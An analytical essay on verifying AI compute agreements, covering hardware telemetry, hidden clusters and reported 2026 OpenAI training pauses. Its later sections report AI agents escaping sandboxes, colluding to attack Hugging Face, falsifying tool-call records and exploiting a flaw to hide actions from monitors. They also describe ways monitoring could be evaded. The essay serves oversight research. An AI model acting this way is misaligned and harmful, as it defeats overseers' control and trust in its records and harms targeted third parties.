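The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has worked with untrusted operators for decades. One of its basic tools is the seal. An inspector might close a container with a loop of wire and a small metal capsule that has unique marks inside. Staff record the marks beforehand and check that they match when the capsule comes back. The seal should make it obvious if someone has opened the container, though it doesn't stop them from doing so.

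The IAEA also leaves cameras and radiation detectors running for months between visits. It keeps the electronics in tamper-evident housings, and many instruments sign their data before it leaves the housing, so only a very short path between the sensor and the signature is unprotected. A power meter or network tap in a data centre could use the same arrangement.

IAEA inspectors sometimes share equipment with a plant's operator or with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. Sharing saves money and space, but the IAEA still has to reach its own conclusions. It may copy the signal close to the sensor, before the signal reaches the operator's electronics, or test the detector with its own radiation source.

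Trusted electronics have been harder to develop, especially for verifying warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, while its owner wants to keep the design secret. Of the two systems Cankaya describes, CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and TRIS uses custom hardware to analyse a simplified radiation measurement. According to Cankaya, three decades of this research produced no jointly trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

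Data centres are harder to monitor than nuclear materials. Plutonium lasts, can be weighed and gives off radiation, and environmental samples can reveal past work with it. A finished calculation may leave nothing behind once the operator deletes the files. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as potentially enough for a bomb, but governments have not agreed on an equivalent amount of computing. AI accelerators also have a far wider range of peaceful uses than plutonium.

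Seals on racks would also need replacing much more often than seals on spent fuel containers, which can stay shut for years. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 interruptions a day. If a third of these required someone to open a rack, inspectors would have to check and replace about 16 seals every day. It would be more practical to seal the taps and meters, which need less frequent repair, and use cameras to watch the racks.

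### Fault, bug or cheating

Suppose the verifier finds that a port's signed total is 4.3 gigabytes lower than the total at the other end of the cable. The firmware may have missed a reset, a part may have failed, or someone may have changed a number. Cankaya warns against treating every technical error as a violation, citing the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons. But if an operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, monitoring deters much less.

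Cankaya borrows a simple model of deterrence from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × penalty > expected gain

In practice, the other side also has to accept that the detected event was cheating, so better investigation can deter more cheating than a better sensor. If a violation has a 95% chance of causing a mismatch, but investigators can prove cheating in only one in five of those mismatches, the chance of a penalty is 19%. Raising the detection rate to 99% would increase this to just 19.8%, while proving half of the cases would increase it to 47.5%.

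The number of innocent cases depends mostly on which faults disturb the records. At the Llama 3 rate, 200,000 GPUs would have about 665 interruptions a week. If one in a hundred left an unexplained mismatch, there would be about seven cases a week, which two investigators could handle if each case took one person a day. Brief link failures could be far more common, with 14,400 a day in Khashab and colleagues' worst case. If one in a hundred of those caused a mismatch, there would be about 1,000 cases a week. Handling them would take 200 investigators, so software would have to resolve nearly all of them.

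The verifier can also look at the overall rate. If there are usually seven cases a week and faults occur independently, 20 or more should occur by chance in fewer than one week in 20,000. Such a jump would show that something had changed, but the change might only be a bad firmware update.

Further tests can narrow down the cause. If the errors follow an optical transceiver when engineers move it to another port, the transceiver is probably faulty. If they appear on every switch with a new software version, and also on a test switch at the manufacturer, a bug is more likely. Mismatches that occur only during certain jobs are more suspicious, but a bug can also depend on the workload.

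Cankaya argues that the two sides need to agree in advance on a procedure that reveals more information at each stage and ends in a reliable finding of error or malice. The working paper leaves the stages open. One possible sequence is:

1. Software repeats the comparison, checks the other end of the link and looks for a matching entry in the repair log. The operator must have committed to the log before it knew which event the verifier would question.
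2. If the mismatch remains, the operator has a fixed time, perhaps three days, to explain it and supply supporting records.
3. The sealed facility examines more records from the same port, job and period, while the operator keeps the suspect part unchanged.
4. Inspectors from both sides remove the part and test it together, with a third party present.
5. If they still disagree, the case goes to a political body, which decides how to respond.

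The early stages must take little effort, since most cases will be innocent. But they can't be unlimited, because every failed or halted check can reveal a little information, and a dishonest verifier could cause faults on purpose to learn the operator's secrets. Cankaya therefore wants an agreed limit on how often faults can occur before they are treated as suspicious.

Nuclear accounting is a useful model for the routine stages. A plant's records never exactly match its measured stock of material, so the IAEA compares the difference with the expected measurement error. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, a gap of 3 kilograms is unremarkable. But the same 1% error could hide the loss of 10 kilograms, more than the IAEA considers potentially enough for a bomb. The expected error in a cluster's readings also has to be small compared with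 the violation the verifier wants to find.

The later stages also have a nuclear precedent. In 1992, the IAEA's analysis of samples from North Korea didn't match what the country had declared about its plutonium. In February 1993, the agency asked for a special inspection of two more sites. North Korea refused, and in April the IAEA's board referred the case to the United Nations Security Council. The agency could detect the discrepancy from the samples, but investigating it further required access that North Korea could withhold.

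Strong inspection powers may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a challenge inspection of another member, but according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, none has ever done so. An agreement on AI would therefore need a rule for cases that nobody takes to the final stage, such as sampling the cluster more often until the mismatches stop.

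## What stays hidden from good instruments

Even if every instrument in a cluster were accurate and the operator passed on every reading unchanged, the verifier would learn only what those instruments measure in the places where they are installed.

### Inside the rack

A tap on the compute fabric misses traffic that stays inside the rack, which is nearly all the traffic in some GPT-type jobs. Baker and colleagues explain that tapping every exchange between chips would require changing hardware that is proprietary or sealed into the same package as the chips. Taps further out capture less, and Baker and colleagues consider them more useful as a supplement to rerunning parts of the declared work than as an independent guarantee.

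A verifier can still try to limit how much work is hidden by using compute accounting. It estimates how much computing the chips did in total, subtracts the declared work and checks whether much is left over. A power meter can help with the total, but converting its readings into an amount of computing is imprecise. According to Baker and colleagues, an AI chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

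Even if the estimate were accurate to within 5%, which would be impressive, 5,000 accelerators in a cluster of 100,000 could do undeclared work and stay within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI development as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, so a 5% error could hide the kind of activity the accounting is supposed to reveal.

### Encrypted traffic

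Encryption scrambles a packet's contents, but the network still needs a readable address to deliver it. An observer can usually see which machines are communicating, when, and how much they send. A 256-megabyte gradient is still about 256 megabytes after encryption, and it still crosses the network at the end of every step. LLMPrism reconstructs training jobs without using the contents of packets, so it should work about as well on encrypted traffic, as should an alarm based on volume.

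Encryption prevents any check that compares contents, unless the verifier has the key. Baker and colleagues point out that sharing the key could weaken the operator's security. Without the key, the verifier might establish that a large model was exchanging gradients every three seconds, but not that it was the declared model.

### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each problem, and a program or another model scores them. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the new version writes the next batch. AI companies use this method to improve models' reasoning, among other things. Writing the answers is inference, even though its purpose is training.

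Generation also takes up much of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured the first 60 training steps on two workloads, one with ordinary answers and one with longer chains of reasoning. Three papers on faster generation, *TAILROLL* (2026), *RollPacker* (2025) and *History Rhymes* (2025), report that generation takes a higher share of the time.

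| Measurement | Type of work | Share of time spent generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Ordinary answers | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Long reasoning | 58% |
| *TAILROLL* | Answers of up to about 16,000 tokens | 62% |
| *RollPacker* | Answers scored by another model | 71% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, up to about 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, up to about 16,000 tokens | 91% |
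| *History Rhymes* | Up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |

Longer answers raise generation's share because a model generates one token at a time, and in the basic method the update can't start until the longest answer is finished. Research on speeding up generation may also favour workloads where generation is slow, but even the lowest figure is about half.

A sensor on a machine that generates these answers may be measuring ordinary inference. In the system that *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes, the generating machines run standard inference software, and separate machines can do the training. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating one batch for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier usually used 30 seconds of GPU readings, and Kimpson and colleagues' shortest tests used five minutes of power data. Either window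 could fall entirely within the generating phase.

A longer view gives the verifier more to work with, because the generating machines need a new copy of the model after each update. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is 200 gigabytes. With steps as long as the 3,135 seconds in *TAILROLL*'s test, each copy of the model would receive an average of

200 gigabytes / 3,135 seconds ≈ 64 megabytes per second

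which is 64 times the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose for traffic between servers. A machine that serves users can keep the same model for weeks. The repeated deliveries could therefore give the training away, as long as the verifier's exemption for loading models didn't cover them. Methods that update only a small part of the model would need much smaller deliveries.

Power draw might offer another clue. *History Rhymes* describes GPUs that finish their answers early and sit idle until the slowest ones are done, so the cluster's power draw should fall towards the end of each batch. Newer systems start the next batch while the previous one is still in use for training, which fills those idle periods and makes the pattern harder to see.

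### Two runs that differ only in their data

Even if the verifier knows that a cluster is training a model, hardware readings don't show what the model is for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, argues that there is "no easily-observable difference" between training a model to benefit society and training one for crime. Both need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

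Suppose two companies each train a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of program code, using the same software and the same number of identical GPUs. Company A removes working attacks on computer systems from its data. Company B leaves them in and removes an equal amount of harmless code. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so each run needs

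6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²² operations

The text doesn't affect this total. An accelerator multiplies tables of numbers whose dimensions depend on the model and the number of tokens, not on what the tokens mean. In both runs, each gradient is 16 gigabytes, the steps take equally long, the traffic bursts have the same size and spacing, and the power rises and falls in the same rhythm. Different numbers may change the power draw very slightly, but nobody could infer the subject of the text from that. Company B's model may be far better at breaking into computers, but no power meter, packet counter or temperature sensor would show it.

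Instruments are better suited to rules about quantity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests converting a data centre's energy use into a rough estimate of the number of operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Four of them set a strict limit on the operations used to train a model, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Both companies would be well below all four limits, although the proposal with the lowest limit would begin monitoring at 10²².

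To tell the two runs apart, the verifier needs evidence about the training data. Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in their memory. The operator would keep a full record of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. By rerunning parts of the training, the verifier could check that the recorded data produced the model in the snapshots. Inspectors could then find the attack code in Company B's data. However, the proposal requires secure firmware on the chips, and many older chips lack the security features this needs.

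Even a complete training record doesn't show what the model can do. Shavit notes that researchers can't yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the amount of computing used to train it, so someone has to test the finished model. Baker and colleagues treat this testing as separate from checking the declaration, and warn that existing tests of risks and safeguards have serious limits.

Many safety rules leave no recognisable trace in the hardware. A company might have to test a model before release or block certain requests, and its accelerators would look much the same whether it complied or not. A rule to stop all work is the main exception, because idle chips use less power and send almost no data. A partial pause, like the one OpenAI announced in August 2026, is harder to confirm because the verifier has to know what the remaining work is for. Instruments in the original cluster also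 can't detect a copy of a finished model running elsewhere.

### Clusters that nobody has declared

An instrument provides no information about a building where it isn't installed. This limits the value of even an excellent monitoring system, because an operator that wants to break the rules will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If the chance of detection is 99% in a declared cluster and 30% in a hidden one, a well-informed violator will use the hidden one and face a 30% risk, even if detection in the declared cluster improves to 99.9%.

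Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification and want each to cover both declared and hidden clusters. Network taps and sensors can't find a hidden cluster, so the scheme pairs them with other measures that can.

| Layer | How it would deal with hidden clusters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips refuse to do work that breaks the rules | Existing chips may be insecure and need replacing |
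| Network taps | Paired with tamper-proof server cases that lock the machine if it breaks the rules | Difficult engineering |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Paired with tracking of chips from factory to destruction | Chips already sold are hard to trace |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report the cluster | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers raise suspicion | Some people lie well |
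| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The pairings in the second and third rows could be swapped. No technical layer is ready to withstand a determined state, but the three layers based on people could start fairly soon.

Wasil and colleagues group ten verification methods by the permission they require. Governments can use satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records without the suspected country's consent. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need access, while location tracking and automatic reports from chips depend on agreements about the hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly distinguish unilateral from cooperative methods. In their view, a state acting alone can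 learn in broad terms what another is investing in chips and power, but can't reliably find out what the chips are computing.

These schemes overlap a great deal but differ on satellites. Wasil and colleagues consider methods that need no consent, including satellite imagery, a valuable starting point. Baker and colleagues list satellite images and inspections only as supplements, because their test is whether a method would still work against a state determined to hide a cluster.

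Chip counts are a good way to estimate how much could be hidden. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify most of these, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where the chip is. Epoch AI had identified facilities containing only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

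New chips are easier to follow because very few companies can make them. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips instead of searching for data centres, partly because computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building could do about four times as much computing after three years of upgrades while drawing the same power.

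Satellites work best on large sites. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and normally needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At a tenth of that size, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or hotel. A facility with the equivalent of 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container. In the one public test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Four is very few, and intelligence agencies may do better.

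Power records can help find sites that might be running AI, but somebody has to look inside to confirm it. Estimates of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts range from 335 to 1,325, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines chip sales records, mandatory reporting and satellite images, and suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to make sure none has become a secret data centre.

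Deliberate concealment makes all of this harder. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could put the equivalent of 100,000 H100s underwater, but only in demanding conditions. Satellites might detect the construction, and maintenance visits could be visible afterwards. Underground sites would be easier to maintain and build in secret than underwater ones, but might be easier to detect once finished.

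Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the efficiency of Meta's Llama 3 run, a site at the lower end of that range could do the same work in about 88 days. Low-communication training might also let an operator combine several smaller sites.

Whistleblowers don't depend on a building's size or appearance, but they do depend on the number of people involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, according to Baker and colleagues. If each had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be

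1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%

With 30 people it would be only 26%. The real figure could be much lower, because a government running a secret project would pick loyal staff and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people needed. They suggest that staff regularly meet the verifier in person, which would make it harder to silence anyone. Financial rewards may also help. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties.

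Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as training needs fewer chips, detecting hidden clusters will stop working before monitoring known ones does. They also find that existing proposals focus on known sites. However, they don't conclude that most research should move to detection, because progress there may be harder.

### What monitoring gives away

Operators and governments worry that even instruments that never record text or model weights will reveal too much. Harack and colleagues write that the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may also make it less secure, and they call this trade-off the central political challenge for some agreements.

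Traffic volumes can disclose the size of a model, which many companies keep secret. In the earlier example, each of eight GPUs sent 448 megabytes per step. An observer who knows the ring method can work backwards to the size of the gradient:

448 megabytes / (2 × 7/8) = 256 megabytes

At two bytes per parameter, the model has 128 million parameters. Large models take more work because operators split them across many accelerators, but LLMPrism recovered from flow records alone how jobs were divided. The step time and number of chips then give a rough idea of how much text the model processes. A competitor could also learn when a large run began, how often it failed and when it ended, which might suggest a release date.

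Inference traffic reveals more about customers. If every token travels in its own packet, an observer can work out the length of an answer by counting packets, even encrypted ones. Hourly totals show how busy a service is, and a cloud provider's records could reveal that a customer had just doubled its GPU use.

Less detailed readings would protect some of these secrets. An hourly total hides the length of a training step, and a rack's power draw reveals less than separate figures for 72 GPUs. But Kimpson and colleagues' method detects training from the same rhythm that reveals the step time, so averaging it away also weakens the evidence. An hourly total can still support a limit on traffic, so the verifier should ask for the least detailed reading that can settle the claim.

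The amount of data that leaves the building also matters, because someone could secretly alter the monitoring software to send out a model instead of the readings. Nine four-byte readings per second come to 36 bytes per second for one GPU and about 3 megabytes per second for the 83,000 GPUs in the Meta cluster. At that rate, the altered software could send out the 1.34 terabytes of DeepSeek-R1 in just over five days. If the software could send only a pass or fail for each GPU once a day, sending the model would take about 350,000 years.

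Baker and colleagues want strict limits on what the monitoring devices can send and how much. They also suggest keeping the devices off the internet, partly to make it harder for a verifier to sabotage the cluster by sending a command to all of them at once. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have checked, where software could analyse sensitive records without showing them to either side's inspectors. Hash commitments would protect the records until someone needed to examine them. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about computing in data centres can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

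A cluster's location is also sensitive, since an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets. But Baker and colleagues consider such a list less sensitive than the models and training methods inside the data centres, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

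## What outsiders have been able to check so far

OpenAI announced two pauses in its training in 2026, one in August and one in September. Both announcements were claims about what its clusters were doing, and many outsiders had reason to check them.

OpenAI paused only some of its training in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. Smaller training runs continued.

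The September pause sounded much broader. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Tool use means letting a model run code, search for information or operate other software.

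OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. For those 22 days, anyone who relied on the September statement would have thought training was still paused.

The length of OpenAI's pause in frontier model training is uncertain. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, counted from 20 September. But OpenAI stopped only one run that day and decided on the wider pause later, so the wider pause must have been shorter than 11 days.

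In the statements quoted in these reports, OpenAI gave no power, network or chip readings, and the reports name no outsider who confirmed that anything had stopped. OpenAI rents much of its computing from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which run data centres with their own power meters and switches and could probably have checked. Their records of the affected racks would have been better evidence than OpenAI's word, though not fully independent, because OpenAI is a very large customer.

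### Taking the September claim apart

Anyone testing the claim would first have to settle what it meant. The words "with tool-use" may apply only to inference, or to training and evaluation as well. If they also apply to training, OpenAI could have kept training its most capable models on ordinary text throughout the pause, because that training involves no tools. The October announcement said that reinforcement learning and internal inference had resumed, which fits this reading but doesn't confirm it. A verifier who detected gradient exchanges on 28 September therefore couldn't have told from them alone whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

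The possible meanings also differ in how well hardware readings could test them.

| Possible claim | Most useful readings | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No training in a named cluster | Traffic on the compute fabric, power per rack | Whether the work moved to another cluster |
| No work on the most capable models | None by themselves | Which model the chips were running |
| No tool use | Traffic between the accelerators and the machines that run the tools | Tools that run on the same server as the model |

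The claim in the top row is the easiest to test, since training usually sends so much more data between servers than inference does. Reinforcement learning makes it harder, because a cluster may spend most of its time generating text between updates. Power could help, but only if the chips actually stopped. Suppose the paused work used 30 megawatts of a 150-megawatt site, and idle chips draw a fifth of their working power. The site's consumption would fall by

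30 × 0.8 = 24 megawatts

or 16%, which any electricity meter would show. If the operator used the same chips to answer customers' requests instead, the total might hardly change. OpenAI did not promise to leave any chips idle.

Hardware readings are least useful for checking the claim in the middle row, which was the main claim in OpenAI's announcement, because the meters and counters described earlier don't identify models. The auditing system that Cankaya and colleagues propose could check samples of the work against declared models, but the operator would have to install the gateway and start saving records before the pause began. It would also have to list the models it meant by "our most capable models" and supply a hash of each one.

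Verifying tool use is more promising than it may seem, because a model's tool calls often go to a separate machine that runs the code and returns the result. If all those machines sat behind one switch, a verifier could watch the switch's byte counters or confirm that someone had unplugged the cable. But if tool use is defined broadly, it includes small programs running next to the model, which the verifier would miss because they would send nothing through the switch.

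OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes network barriers that cut the entire training cluster off from the internet. This claim suits a physical check better than any of the earlier ones. An inspector could tap each cable leaving the building and record where packets go. Measuring only the volume of traffic wouldn't be enough, because an agent sending one kilobyte every second would add just 0.0008% to a connection that normally carries 1 gigabit per second.

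So far, the only reported tests of this barrier are OpenAI's own. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out, and The Tribune quotes its finding that they could escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before training resumed. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

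### What investigators received after the Hugging Face attack

Outsiders learned much more about the incident that led to the August pause. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

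OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the terms in unusual detail. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the range of dates, agreed with them on seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the published report. Their investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR took no payment apart from roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

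METR relied mainly on records supplied by OpenAI rather than hardware readings: a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, but it could ask for more data and often got it.

OpenAI also chose which records the investigators saw. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and wider search, some of which were also in the first set.

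The investigators then tested for gaps by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of it because some had missing parts. This is good evidence against careless omissions, but weaker evidence against an operator that had edited both sets of records to match, which nothing in the report suggests. The same is true of comparing the byte counters at the two ends of a cable.

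Outsiders could check one date against a record that OpenAI didn't control. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts match that date. OpenAI couldn't have given a different end date for the attack without contradicting its own victim.

The investigation also found that agents had tried to alter the operator's records. Most of the verification proposals barely address this risk and focus instead on alteration by the operator. Just over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had deliberately falsified. The ones that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no case in which an agent had erased its past records, but couldn't rule it out. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on the system that stored the message board, and OpenAI made its copy the next day.

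An honest operator may therefore pass on false logs without knowing it. A glass splitter or a power meter with its own data line would help even if outsiders trust the company, because software in the cluster can't rewrite the readings. Switch counter readings stored in an ordinary database would lose most of that advantage.

Network records might also have helped establish when individual actions took place. The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them. Flow records from a switch would have shown when each machine contacted the shared system, to within a fraction of a second. They would not have shown what the agents wrote or why, for which transcripts are far better evidence.

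The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. In this case, METR couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had blocked access to it, reportedly for its own researchers as well.

### Evaluators inside the company

At around the same time, METR and Redwood tried a different arrangement with OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the software that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and they used OpenAI's computers, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got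 a broad summary from which OpenAI could cut sensitive material. This time, the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had cut.

The evaluators had enough access to find flaws, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked this.

For models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, an estimated 75 to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, which left 6 to 25% that the monitoring could not cover. Hardware counters on the inference servers could help with such an estimate by measuring total traffic without depending on the software under review. If the counters showed that the servers had sent out 10 billion tokens'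 worth of data in a day, and the monitoring software had logged 8 billion, somebody would have to explain the difference.

The published terms don't mention readings of that kind. The same is true of an earlier exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. Evaluators have mostly asked how the models behave, and the obvious way to find out is to examine the models and their transcripts.

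Outsiders may get more access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. Some employees can see power and network dashboards, so an evaluator with the same permissions could have watched the September pause as it happened. The evaluator would still have relied on the operator's instruments and computers, but that would have been much better than learning about the pause three weeks late.

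### What the rules allow

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the bodies considered here. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a model's developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine developers that refuse.

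Neither article mentions hardware telemetry. "Other technical means" might include a power log, but the access is meant for evaluating the model, not the facility where it was trained. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it would be poorly suited to checking a pause in work on unreleased models.

The Act comes closest to hardware evidence in Annex XI, which lists what a developer's technical documentation must contain, including the computing used for training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Comparing the computing and energy figures could expose a mistake in either one. But a developer that doesn't know its energy consumption may estimate it from the computing. If it then reports half the computing it used, its energy figure will also be halved, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

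American arrangements offer less for now. The audits under Illinois's SB 315 don't begin until 2028. The White House accord that OpenAI and five other companies signed in September 2026 provides for an external auditor but is voluntary, so the auditor has no legal right to install a meter or read a switch.

### Looking from above

Outsiders can examine sites in satellite images without anyone's permission. Epoch AI combines these images with building permits and other public records to estimate the power capacity of large data centres. Cooling equipment is the main clue, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the machines that remove it usually stand on the roof or beside the building.

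If an image shows 100 cooling units that can each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, the site could support up to 150 megawatts, or about 128 if 15 of the units are spares. At the Meta site described earlier, 150 megawatts supported about 83,000 GPUs, or 1.8 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of everything else. A similar site would therefore hold roughly 71,000 to 83,000 GPUs. Outsiders can make this good estimate without asking the operator for data, and repeated images can show when a new building gets its cooling.

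But these are estimates of capacity, since the cooling units are on the roof whether the chips are training a model, serving customers or switched off. Heat is in principle a better sign of use, but public satellites measure it too rarely and too coarsely. The two Landsat satellites now in service together pass over a given place once every eight days, and their heat sensors have a resolution of about 100 metres. They would pass over once or twice during an 11-day pause, and would need a clear sky to measure the heat. A cluster that switched from training to inference would stay about as warm as before.

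### Tools from the chip makers

In December 2025, NVIDIA described an optional monitoring service for owners of its data-centre GPUs, which may be an early version of a more direct method. The customer installs a small program that sends readings to a dashboard hosted by NVIDIA. The readings include power draw, utilisation, memory bandwidth and the health of the links between GPUs. NVIDIA designed it to help customers find hot spots and failing parts.

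The service is attractive to a verifier because a second company receives the readings as they are made. If an operator had enrolled the right cluster in September, NVIDIA could have seen utilisation fall and then rise again on 1 October. The operator couldn't easily have rewritten those figures afterwards, but it could still have left some GPUs out. The readings would also have passed through the operator's own software first, an objection Gargiulo and Kulp raise against all telemetry of this type. The service is voluntary, and NVIDIA presented it as a tool for customers, not regulators.

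Reuters reported the same month that NVIDIA had also built software to check which country a chip is in. It measures how long the chip takes to exchange messages with NVIDIA's servers. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

200 × *t* / 2 kilometres

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres of that server. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because a busy network can also delay replies from nearby chips. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where its owner says, but it can't find a missing one.

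Smuggling is the main reason for interest in location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed requiring export-controlled chips to have some form of location check within six months of the bill becoming law. That would help with undeclared clusters, where owners' records are of little use. It would not have helped check OpenAI's pauses, since nobody doubted where the chips were.
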